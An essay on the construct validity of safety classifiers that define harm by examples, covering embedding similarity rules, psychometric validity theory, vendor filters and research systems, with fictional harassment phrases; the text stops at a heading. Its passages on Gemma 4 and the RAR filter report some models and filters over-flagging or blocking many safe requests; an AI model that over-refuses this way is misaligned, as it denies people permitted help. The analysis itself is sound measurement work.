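# Construct validity of harm definitions built from examples in safety classifiers

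## Filters that define harm by example, and what it means to call them valid

A safety classifier, or filter for short, is a program that decides whether a text or image falls into a category of harm, usually to block it. Filters screen what people type into chatbots, what the chatbots answer, and what users post on social platforms. One common way to specify a category is to supply examples. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* describes how customers of Amazon's cloud service can keep a chatbot off a subject. The customer enters a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each. A bank that doesn't want its assistant to give investment advice might enter the phrase "Should I invest in gold?" The filter then checks prompts and answers against the topic. A busy service may make millions of these decisions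 based on a name and at most 700 characters.

Investment advice is a fairly easy case. If the customer names the filter "harassment", five phrases have to represent threats, insults, sexual remarks and unwanted contact, however people word them. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they try to measure broad traits such as anxiety or intelligence with a limited set of test items. Over the past century they have developed ways to check a test's construct validity, which is how far evidence and theory support reading its score as a measure of what the test is named for.

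### Rules, training sets and exemplars

Examples are one way to define a category. Another is a written rule, which states the boundary in words that a moderator or a language model applies to each message. A third is a large labelled training set. People label thousands of messages as harassing or harmless, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, without anyone stating the boundary in words. A filter built on exemplars, the general term for examples that help define a category, judges new content by its similarity to a short list of them.

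Approaches vary even within one company's products. The "standard" service in Microsoft's *Custom categories* trains a new model on 50 to 5,000 positive samples, which can take several hours. Its "rapid" service, meant for sudden incidents, looks for content close in meaning to a newly emerged pattern. Plain blocklists catch only exact text. Products also combine approaches. AWS, for example, takes a definition along with example phrases.

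Defining harm by example leaves more unspecified than other kinds of definition do. A person can read five example phrases in ten seconds and still not know whether the category includes a sarcastic compliment, because that depends on how the program computes similarity.

### Similarity scores and error counts

A common design begins by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar items lie close together. A separate model, trained on a great deal of text, produces the list, which often runs to hundreds of numbers. The program then compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

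cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The denominator divides out the lengths, so that only direction counts. For example, with two numbers per text, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated. The operator picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it.

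Operators usually measure how well this works by comparing the filter's decisions with human labels. Suppose a platform runs a harassment filter over 10,000 messages and has people label every one.

| | Labelled harassing | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked it | 120 | 60 |
| Filter let it through | 80 | 9,740 |

Precision is the share of blocked messages that were harassing, 120 out of 180, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harassing messages that the filter blocked, 120 out of 200, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.63. Accuracy would be misleading here because the filter is right on 98.6 percent of messages, only slightly more than the 98 percent that a filter that blocked nothing would get right.

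Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold catches 160 of the 200 harassing messages but also blocks 240 harmless ones. Recall rises to 0.80, precision falls to 0.40 and F1 drops to 0.53. Whether the lower threshold is worse depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a blocked joke. F1 doesn't account for that difference, because it always gives precision and recall equal weight.

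All of these figures measure a filter's agreement with the labels, which are taken as correct. If the labellers' guidelines equate harassment with abusive language, a filter that detects abusive language will score well, and letting through a message such as "I know which bus your daughter takes" will count as correct.

### Four levels between an idea and a score

Harassment is what social scientists call a construct, an abstract idea that a measure is meant to capture but that nobody observes directly. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to trace the steps from the abstract idea to a number. The scheme has four levels, and harassment can illustrate each.

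The *background concept* is everything people mean by "harassment" in employment law, in schools and on message boards, including their disagreement over whether one rude message is enough. The *systematized concept* is one explicit formulation of it. A platform might settle on "a message aimed at an identifiable person that threatens or degrades them, or that continues contact they have asked to stop", and then list the observable features that count towards it. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure that produces the scores, made up of the sample phrases, the embedding model and the threshold. The *measurements* are the scores themselves, such as 0.83 for one message and 0.41 for another.

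Wallach and colleagues examine a related case, text that demeans social groups. They break the concept into linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and propose counting each pattern and adding up the counts. Listing the patterns lets other people see what is missing. A colleague might notice that the list has no slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational".

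Defining a filter by examples makes it easy to skip the systematized concept. Someone with a general sense of harassment can type in five phrases, which are already part of the instrument, without first defining harassment. AWS's 200-character definition is a small step towards an explicit formulation. Wallach and colleagues describe this jump from background concept to instrument as typical of machine learning. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. The crowdworkers involved had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, for instance on whether a true generalization counts as one.

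Without a systematized concept, it is hard to tell whether a complaint about the filter is a dispute over its phrases or over what counts as harassment. Suppose the filter lets through ten polite messages from a former partner whom the recipient has asked to stop writing. The operator may have wanted to cover such messages and chosen poor phrases, which an engineer can repair. Or the operator may never have regarded polite messages as harassment. In that case the dispute is about the concept, and the people who receive such messages have as much standing in it as the engineers.

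### What psychologists came to mean by validity

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, validity was a statistical index in the first half of the twentieth century. A test was valid to the extent that its scores predicted a criterion, which stood for the true amount of the attribute being measured. Precision and recall follow the same logic, with human labels as the criterion.

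Content validity rests on different evidence, namely how well a measure's items represent every part of the construct and nothing outside it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the classic procedure, which is to define a universe of items and sample systematically within it. This suits a spelling test, whose universe is a word list, but harassment has no such list, and people disagree about what it would include.

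Cronbach and Meehl wrote for situations like this, where nobody accepts any criterion or universe of content as entirely adequate. They imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who has rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating and the test are both partial samples of the same trait, so the rating shouldn't automatically count as the truth against which the test is judged. A labeller who has seen one message out of a long exchange is in much the same position as the psychiatrist.

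Cronbach and Meehl's alternative was to spell out what else should be true if a test measures what it is named for. They called this web of expected relations a nomological network. In their main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, which could reflect either anxiety or academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These further results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-made measures in economics, compare a nomological network to a set of restrictions that each narrow the range of plausible measures, though none is proof on its own.

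A nomological network for a harassment filter might predict that people who receive high-scoring messages block the sender more often, and that scores stay low when a victim quotes an insult to report it. If either prediction fails, that is evidence of a problem with the filter or the theory of harassment, but the failure alone is not enough to tell which.

The approach also gives a rough estimate of how much of a test's variance reflects the intended construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a relevant laboratory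 problem, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity, so the true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. Similarly, if a platform's definition of harassment made swearing irrelevant, but its harassment score correlated 0.50 with the presence of swear words, about a quarter of the score's variance would be due to swearing.

None of this helps people who disagree about the construct itself. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if one user of a test takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that the test works will convince the first that it does not.

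### Too narrow and too broad

By the end of the twentieth century, many psychologists had stopped treating content, criterion and construct validity as alternatives a test developer could choose among. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined them into one judgment about whether evidence and theory support how people interpret and use a score. On this view, validity is a property of the score's meaning and has to be argued again for each use. A harassment score might be good enough for sending a message to a moderator's queue but far from good enough for closing an account.

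Messick named two main threats to validity, and held that both operate in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure is too narrow to include important parts of the construct. For example, a filter built only from insults may miss threats and stalking. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means differences in score that come from something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading skill, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge deserves. A filter has the same fault if it gives a message a higher score for being in a certain dialect or on a topic that harassers favour. A filter built from one short list can easily have both faults, so that it misses a quiet threat and blocks a support group.

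People can disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick notes that skill at communicating mathematics seems to contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards asked for. Crude language between friends raises a similar question for a harassment filter, which no statistic computed from the scores will settle.

Messick also included the consequences of testing in validity, but he counted bad consequences against a test only when a flaw in the measurement caused them. Critics of filters could use this qualification more often. When a filter blocks one group's messages more than another's, the measurement is at fault if the cause is badly chosen exemplars. If the cause is a real difference in how much the groups harass, the measurement is sound and the problem is one of social policy.

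### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is separate from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result again when nothing relevant has changed. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the example of a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low, which is reliable but not valid.

Software can easily produce scores that are consistent but not valid. An embedding filter with fixed phrases and a fixed model will normally give a message the same score on every run. If all its phrases contain swear words, it might give "Happy birthday, you magnificent bastard" 0.82 and the message about the daughter's bus 0.20 every time. Repeating the test would not reveal that these scores are a poor measure of harm.

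A reliable filter should give similar scores to similar inputs, as well as the same score when an input is repeated. A filter can fail the first test, for example if a misspelling lowers a threat's score from 0.85 to 0.60. But a filter that passes both tests could still be measuring profanity rather than harm.

### The theory reaches machine learning

Computer scientists mostly test a model by how well it predicts data it has not seen. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that this overlooks the choice of what to predict, which is often a source of harm. One of their cases is software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, and it used future costs as a proxy for need. In one model, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. Black patients had different past costs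 from white patients with the same needs because their access to care was different, so predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

Jacobs and Wallach draw on psychometrics to distinguish seven aspects of validity. Besides content validity, they include whether scores look plausible, agree with sound measures of the same construct, differ from measures of other constructs, predict related outcomes, support known hypotheses, and have acceptable consequences. They warn that agreement proves little when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending, treats arrests as a proxy for crimes, and it would probably agree with other programs that do the same. Two harassment filters built from similar phrase lists could likewise agree without measuring harassment well.

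Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, used a method that resembles an exemplar filter to measure how strongly word embeddings associate professions with social groups. Their score is the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two word lists. They took the lists from earlier research and tested the new measure and several older ones using eight criteria of validity and reliability. The new measure closely tracked trends in American employment, while some of the older ones showed no correlation with those trends or moved in the opposite direction. All were intended to measure social bias, so a sensible-looking word list does not guarantee that the score computed from it is meaningful.

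Wallach and colleagues later extended the argument to generative AI, and two of their suggestions apply directly to filters. They suggest checking that a measure of demeaning text does more than detect hostile or negative text. They also suggest examining what happens when someone uses the measure to suppress content, since it may also remove answers to members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still says that construct validity receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

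### Does harm cause the score?

Some psychometricians think the view of validity developed from Cronbach and Meehl to Messick is mistaken. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat exists and makes mercury expand. On this account, researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score instead of how the attribute correlates with others.

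Harm does not fit this causal account of validity well. To call a message harassing is partly to describe it and partly to judge that nobody should have to put up with it. The descriptive part may have ordinary causes and effects, but it is hard to see how the wrongness of a message could change a cosine similarity. A strict reader of Borsboom and colleagues might conclude that no filter measures harm, and that the best ones measure something related that does affect their scores. One candidate is the sender's wish to frighten, which influences the choice of words and, through them, the embedding. That label would be narrower, and it would leave out the oblivious admirer who writes forty times a day and means no harm.

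In Wallach and colleagues' framework, a concept may either cause the observable phenomena or be defined by them. If a platform stipulates that harassment consists of certain features, a count of those features can be correct without any hidden attribute behind it. The measure is then only as good as the stipulation, and choosing the stipulation is a question of values. Jacobs and Wallach reached a similar conclusion about fairness, and asked that people debate such questions openly instead of obscuring them with mathematics.

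This position looks more workable for harm, but the demand for a causal path is still partly justified. In a filter that scores each message separately against its exemplars, the path is short enough to check, because the text determines the embedding and the embedding determines the similarity. Facts outside the text that make a message harassing, such as the thirty-nine messages before it or a court order between the two people, therefore cannot affect the score.

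## How a list of examples becomes a decision to block

Suppose a small platform wants a filter for harassment, and someone on its staff types in five sample phrases:

1. "You'd better watch your back"
2. "I know where you live"
3. "You're pathetic and everyone hates you"
4. "Send me a photo of you undressed"
5. "I'll keep writing until you answer"

The platform, its phrases and the similarity scores below are fictional. The program turns each phrase into an embedding and stores it as an anchor, an example in vector form that it can compare with new content.

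The filter might receive the message "I know where your new flat is". The sender may be a stalker, or a friend who has offered to help with the move. The five anchors alone don't determine whether the filter blocks the message. The program also needs a rule that turns the message's similarities to the anchors into one decision, and different rules give different answers for this message.

### The closest anchor or the average

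The simplest rule takes the highest similarity between the message **x** and any of the *n* anchors **a**₁ to **a**ₙ, and compares it with a threshold τ:

block if max cos(**x**, **a**ᵢ) ≥ τ

Another rule takes the average:

block if (1/*n*) Σ cos(**x**, **a**ᵢ) ≥ τ

Suppose the filter has only the first three phrases, and the message's similarities to them are 0.62, 0.81 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.75, the highest-similarity rule blocks the message because 0.81 is above the threshold. The averaging rule lets it through because the average is only 0.61.

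Adding the other two phrases, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.47, leaves the highest similarity at 0.81 but lowers the average to 0.52. A new anchor can never lower the highest similarity, so under that rule a longer list can only make the filter block more. Under the averaging rule, adding a phrase for a new kind of harassment makes the filter less sensitive to the kinds already on the list.

The averaging rule can even miss its own examples. If every pair of the five phrases has a similarity of 0.5, a message that repeats "I know where you live" word for word gets an average of (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60, well below the threshold of 0.75. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.55, but the filter would then also block a message that scores 0.56 against every phrase, perhaps only because it is irritable and addressed to "you". Averaging works better for a category whose members resemble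 one another, such as questions about investing, than for one that combines threats, insults and sexual demands, which have less in common.

The highest-similarity rule has a different weakness, because one badly chosen phrase can make the filter block many harmless messages. If "I know where you live" scores as similar to ordinary messages about parcels and lifts home, the filter blocks those too, however sensible the other four phrases are.

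### Why a filter needs safe examples

An operator can also average the anchors' embeddings first, into a single vector called a prototype, and then measure each message's similarity to it. When all the embeddings have length 1, this similarity equals the message's average similarity to the anchors divided by the prototype's length. That length is the same for every message, so the two methods rank messages in the same order and only the threshold has to change.

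Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested the reverse of this rule, which scores a chatbot's responses by their similarity to the average safe response. The two main comparisons used human-labeled data in which each prompt had both safe and unsafe answers, so a difference in topic could not produce the result. Kadadekar measured the chance that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across four embedding models, the result was between 0.457 and 0.545. On one of the two datasets, scoring by response length alone did better, at 0.595.

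The algebra explains how this can happen. Let **μ**ₛ be the average embedding of the safe responses and **μ**ᵤ that of the unsafe ones. On average, safe responses outscore unsafe ones on similarity to the safe prototype by

(|**μ**ₛ|² − **μ**ᵤ · **μ**ₛ) / |**μ**ₛ|

and nothing forces this to be positive. With two numbers per embedding, let **μ**ₛ be (0.6, 0.3) and **μ**ᵤ be (0.8, 0.1). The safe responses then average 0.67 on similarity to "safe", while the unsafe ones average 0.76. The unsafe responses simply extend further in the direction that both groups share.

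Scoring along the difference **μ**ₛ − **μ**ᵤ fixes the direction problem, because the average gap is then |**μ**ₛ − **μ**ᵤ|², which can't be negative. In Kadadekar's tests, this raised the range to between 0.588 and 0.738 on the same embeddings. Most of that improvement required between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses, many more than five. But neither score would make a usable filter. With one of the embedding models and a threshold meant to let through 5 percent of unsafe responses, the difference score accepted only 17.0 percent of the safe responses in one dataset, and the safe prototype accepted 6.1 percent.

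Swapping the labels leaves the algebra unchanged, so a prototype built only from harassing phrases has the same weakness, although Kadadekar didn't test that case. The result is for a single average and applies less to the highest-similarity rule. Still, a similarity of 0.81 to a threat doesn't mean much unless we know how similar harmless messages are to the same threat.

One way to build that check into the filter is to store safe exemplars along with the unsafe ones and look at a message's nearest neighbours. The filter can find the *k* closest exemplars and let their labels vote. Or it can compare distances, as *Geometry-Lite* (2026) does with the internal activations of a language model as it processes a prompt. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the margin is

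margin = (mean distance to the *k* nearest unsafe exemplars) − (mean distance to the *k* nearest safe exemplars)

A positive margin means that the prompt leans towards safe.

Suppose the platform adds two harmless phrases to its list, "I know where you live, I'll drop your keys off" and "Is your new flat near the station?" The message about the flat has similarities of 0.88 and 0.78 to them. With *k* = 2, its mean distance to the unsafe exemplars is (0.19 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.285, and to the safe ones (0.12 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.17. The margin is 0.115, so the message passes. If the safe exemplars had all been chat about football, their distances would have been much larger and the filter would have blocked the message. With this rule, the platform's definition of harassment depends as much on its choice of harmless examples as on the five original phrases.

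### Exemplars inside a prompt

An operator can also put the exemplars straight into a language model's prompt. The prompt lists the phrases with their labels, adds the new message and asks for a verdict. The score is then the probability that the model gives to a particular answer:

score = P("unsafe" | exemplars, **x**)

This is only loosely a formula, because the probability depends on billions of parameters that encode everything else the model learned in training, including much about harassment.

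Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested three ways of choosing examples for models moderating posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave each model ten safe posts and, for each kind of harm, ten past moderation decisions. They chose these decisions at random, by closeness to the average embedding for that kind of harm, or by closeness to the post under review. Most models did best with the examples closest to the average. With the examples closest to the post, performance dropped sharply because the models flagged too much, often as "rude". They may have done so because only the harmful examples were chosen to resemble the post.

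Some models were far too strict even with the better examples. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, flagged 7.1 percent of a random sample of posts, while human annotators had judged only 2.7 percent of the sample unsafe. It caught 92 percent of the unsafe posts, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct. Gemini 3.5 did better, with an F1 score within 0.01 of its best result with a written policy.

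### What vendors disclose

The platform's five phrases would fit into Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service with the denied topics. AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig*, a reference page for programmers, lists the definition as required and the phrases as optional. It still gives a 200-character limit for definitions, but that limit now applies only to the older Classic tier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that June, and its definitions can run to 1,000 characters, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. A customer who needs more room can therefore write a longer definition, but still can't enter more than five phrases.

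AWS also tells customers not to include examples, instructions or exceptions in a definition. One definition it warns against is "All contents except medical information". The fictional platform therefore shouldn't write "threats, except when a victim quotes one to report it". It can't show the exception with a sample phrase either, because every sample phrase has to be an example of the forbidden topic. The form has no place for the harmless lookalikes that a nearest-neighbour rule would use to draw the boundary.

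AWS doesn't disclose how the service compares a message with the definition and the phrases, so customers can only learn by experiment whether any of the rules above applies and how much weight the phrases carry relative to the definition. Bedrock makes this fairly easy, since a customer can set a topic to report matches without blocking them, and then see how changing a phrase affects which messages it detects in real traffic.

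Microsoft discloses somewhat more about custom categories in Azure, its cloud service. For text, the rapid version combines a search over embeddings with what Microsoft calls a lightweight classifier. According to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, the customer names and defines an "incident", adds a few examples and deploys it, and the service then starts to detect similar content. The customer can later look up and delete individual examples. A customer who suspects that the example "I know where you live" is causing false alarms could delete it and run the same messages again.

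The standard version requires at least 50 positive samples. Negative samples are optional, and the total can reach 10,000. The customer also supplies a definition of up to 1,000 characters. Before training the classifier, the service uses a language model to expand the dataset from the definition and samples. The finished category therefore depends partly on text that nobody at the platform wrote and perhaps nobody there has read. The service returns only a yes or no for each message, so the customer has no threshold to adjust. Both versions remain in Microsoft's documentation, and the product page, *Foundry Safety*, still offers categories trained from examples under the product's new name.

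The best-documented rule belongs to an image filter. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, describe the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. After the generator makes a picture, a model called CLIP, which can embed both images and text, turns it into a vector. The checker compares that vector with 17 fixed ones, each of which represents an unwanted concept and has its own threshold:

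block if cos(**x**, **a**ᵢ) > τᵢ for any *i* from 1 to 17

If the picture's similarity to any of the 17 anchors exceeds that anchor's threshold, the user gets a black image. This is the highest-similarity rule with separate thresholds, so that a vague concept can require a closer match than a specific one.

The code is public, so this filter's arithmetic is much easier to inspect than Bedrock's. It is harder to tell what the filter covers, because the developers published the vectors without the concepts they represent. A reader can't spot a missing concept in rows of several hundred numbers as easily as in a list of five phrases. Researchers later worked out that all 17 concepts concerned nudity, so the filter did not cover violence.

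### Class-RAG and where the meaning sits

Researchers at Meta built Class-RAG, a filter for prompts to generative AI that combines a library of examples with a language model (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The library stores each example's text, label and embedding, along with a short explanation of the label. An embedding model converts the incoming prompt into a vector, and a search program finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned for this task, then takes in the prompt and the four examples and outputs a single word. The filter's score is the probability of "unsafe".

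This design is attractive because operators can update it quickly. When a new kind of harmful prompt appears, they can add an exemplar that takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a model takes days or weeks.

The team built the library from CoPro, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts about harmful concepts. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts and the unsafe prompts separately into seven clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster. This gave them 7,050 exemplars, of which 3,484 were safe and 3,566 unsafe. A larger Llama model wrote the explanations.

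Some of the exemplars and explanations in the training data are strange. One sample includes "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery" as an unsafe exemplar, with the explanation that it might encourage self-harm. The same sample includes "the surgeon's confident hand maneuvers the scalpel, conducting precise surgery" as a safe exemplar. It is hard to think of a concept of harm that includes one of these sentences and excludes the other. In another sample, the stored explanation for an unsafe exemplar about an old man telling stories is an error message.

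None of this hurt the filter's results on CoPro's own test prompts. Chen and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. Class-RAG and a Llama 3 model trained without exemplars both scored 1.000. A perfect score against labels like the surgeon's mainly shows that a model can learn those labels.

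Exemplars made much more difference on I2P++, a dataset outside the training data that mixes unsafe prompts for image generators with ordinary photo captions. With the original library, Class-RAG scored only 0.229. Without changing the model, the team then added as many as 1,691 exemplars from parts of I2P++ and a second dataset that they had kept separate from the test prompts.

| Exemplars added to the original 7,050 | Area under the precision-recall curve on I2P++ |
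|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 |
| 212 | 0.548 |
| 425 | 0.634 |
| 850 | 0.685 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 |

The first 212 exemplars account for more than half of the total gain. The team picked them by clustering, so even this small set was spread across the new data. The last doubling, from 850 to 1,691, still added about 0.11, which suggests a larger library would have helped further. Retrieving eight exemplars per prompt instead of four raised the score to 0.839.

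It is less clear how much of the gain came from measuring harm better. The new exemplars came from the same sources as the test prompts, so they matched those prompts unusually well. An operator who adds exemplars after one incident can't expect such a close match with the next one. Also, the safe items in I2P++ were all photo captions, which the team assumed were harmless. A captions exemplar could therefore raise the score just by helping the model recognise captions.

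Poorly matched exemplars may even be worse than none. Class-RAG scored 0.377 on I2P++ with no exemplars in the prompt, but only 0.229 with four exemplars from the original library.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that helps show where such a filter's definition of harm is stored. They reversed every safe and unsafe label in the original library, removed the explanations, and ran the CoPro test again. All the decisions should have reversed if the library alone defined harm, and none if the model alone did. 99.49 percent of the safe prompts became unsafe (8,142 of 8,184), but only 12.29 percent of the unsafe prompts became safe (1,115 of 9,076).

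The filter behaved roughly as if a sign of harm from either the exemplars or the model's own training was enough to block a prompt. It nearly always blocked prompts when only the exemplars indicated harm, and usually did when only the training did. Chen and colleagues attribute the latter result to the safety training that Llama 3 had already received. Their own further training on CoPro could also have contributed, since the test used prompts and labels from the same collection, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

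Operators of such a filter can add to its definition of harm much more easily than they can remove something from it. Suppose the fictional platform used this design and found that it kept blocking "Happy birthday, you magnificent bastard". Adding the greeting as a safe exemplar might have little effect if the model's training already associates "bastard" with abuse. Even a careful review of the exemplars covers only part of what the filter treats as harassment, because the rest is in the model and can't be read from a list.

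### Newer filters with and without a model as judge

Several filters from 2025 and 2026 make the final decision without a language model. *RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) adds flagged documents describing harmful intentions to the collection a chatbot searches before it answers. The chatbot refuses a question if its search returns too many flagged documents, ranks one too high, or finds one that matches too closely. The flagged documents don't have to look like harmful questions, but they do have to lie near them in the embedding space.

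In Buonocore and Parimbelli's test, the filter blocked 88.8 percent of unsafe questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 69.4 percent. But the filter blocked about a quarter of the safe questions, compared with 7 percent for Claude. The comparison favoured the filter because its flagged documents covered each of the dataset's 98 subtopics, and the test questions came from the same subtopics. Buonocore and Parimbelli acknowledge that the filter's performance is limited by the quality of its collection of harmful documents.

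Other filters use embeddings but don't keep the examples. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, assembled 30,568 prompts, turned them into embeddings of 384 numbers and tried seven kinds of classifier. One of them consults the five nearest neighbours and so has to keep its examples. Another, logistic regression, reduces them to a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, and computes the probability of harm as

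*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*))

By default the filter blocks a prompt if *p* is at least 0.25. The system caught 95.9 percent of harmful prompts and took about 38 milliseconds for each.

Training the weights can extract more information from the same embeddings. In Kadadekar's two main comparisons, logistic regression scored between 0.632 and 0.843, against 0.588 to 0.738 for the difference between averages. But with trained weights, the operator can't point to the example that caused a decision, or correct the filter by relabelling one. Changing the definition requires training the weights again.

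CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, keeps its examples and uses a great many of them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a library of 40,000 labelled posts about antagonism between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. For each new post, the system retrieves the 16 nearest cases. Like the concepts in the Stable Diffusion filter, each case has its own threshold, and it votes only if the new post is similar enough:

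case *i* votes for its label if cos(**x**, **a**ᵢ) ≥ τᵢ

The label with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to the label with the higher average similarity. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. In the harassment filter, the operator might set a threshold of 0.90 for "I know where you live", because friends say it too. The message about the flat, with a similarity of 0.81, would then get no vote from that phrase, and if no other phrase reached its threshold, a moderator would decide.

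Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the platform changes its policy. A revision with new exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their dataset. They updated the labels and thresholds in the library but did not change any of the models. Averaged over the four levels, CaseLaw's precision fell from 84.6 to 82.9 percent and its recall from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. For a version of Class-RAG, precision and recall both fell from about 79 percent to about 66 percent.

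The label-flipping experiment makes that difference less surprising. Class-RAG passes its exemplars to a trained classifier, which can keep applying an older definition. In CaseLaw, each label only counts as a vote. If there were only two labels, reversing all of them would reverse every automatic decision, in both directions. Lu and colleagues describe the method as "training-free", but people still have to decide which cases the new policy affects.

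In CaseLaw, a model also determines part of the definition. Before any comparison, this model, NoteCap, condenses each post into a structured summary that includes a few fragments of the original it rates most relevant to possible risk. The team trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, precision on the unsafe ones was 67.4 percent with embeddings of the full posts and 87.7 percent with embeddings of NoteCap's summaries. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depends on what NoteCap has learned to select as suspicious. If it leaves out the sentence that makes a post harmful, the search may never find the right precedent.

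The make-up of the library also affects the vote. Lu and colleagues advise operators to keep the number of cases for each label balanced, because a label with many more cases can win votes for that reason alone. They also recommend cases that differ clearly from one another. Twenty near-copies of one threat add almost nothing to the range of harassment that a filter covers, but they can outvote a better match. If the label on the original was wrong, all twenty repeat the mistake.

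## What examples leave undecided, compared with written definitions

Most people who read the fictional platform's five phrases would feel that they know what it wants to block. But two of these readers could have different categories in mind, and they couldn't tell this from the list.

### Two readings of the same five phrases

One staff member might define harassment by its effect, as any message that would frighten, humiliate or pressure the recipient. Another might define it by intent, as any message meant to frighten, humiliate or pressure someone. All five phrases fit both definitions, but other messages fit only one.

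| Message | Defined by effect | Defined by intent |
|---|---|---|
| "I know where you live" | Harassment | Harassment |
| A smitten stranger writes, "I waited outside your office again, I love seeing you smile" | Harassment | Not harassment |
| Someone tells a group chat, "Everyone message Dana tonight until she quits" | Not harassment | Harassment |

No filter can satisfy both definitions, and the five phrases don't favour either.

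A finite list of examples leaves open how to classify every message that isn't on it. Suppose only 20 different messages existed and the list labelled five of them as harassment. Each of the other 15 could be harassment or not, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different categories would fit the list. Each further labelled example would halve that number, so ten more would leave 32. The number of possible real messages has no such limit. A list of only harmful messages also never rules out the category that includes every message.

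Most of these categories are implausible, such as one that consists of the five phrases plus birthday greetings. People narrow the options with what they already know about harassment, and a program narrows them with its embedding model and threshold. The filter therefore applies one particular category, but nobody at the platform chose it. People can't use common sense to choose between defining harassment by effect and defining it by intent, because both definitions are sensible.

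Longer lists of examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that even a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples is not given the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Sometimes the content alone can't determine the label. The test set in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image filters, includes pairs in which the image is the same but the correct decision changes with the policy.

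Without a stated construct, the platform also has nothing to validate its list against. Suppose 200 messages in a test set are harassing by effect and 200 by intent, with 150 in both groups. A filter that applied the effect definition perfectly would have a precision and recall of 1.00 against the effect labels and 0.75 against the intent labels. The five phrases can't establish which result is right.

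*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) examines HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. HarmBench sorts the requests into seven named categories but gives no criteria for where each category ends, so users can only infer the definitions from the examples. At least two popular tools for attacking chatbots, Promptfoo and Garak, draw on HarmBench, so people who use them to compare filters inherit its unstated boundaries.

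### The case for examples

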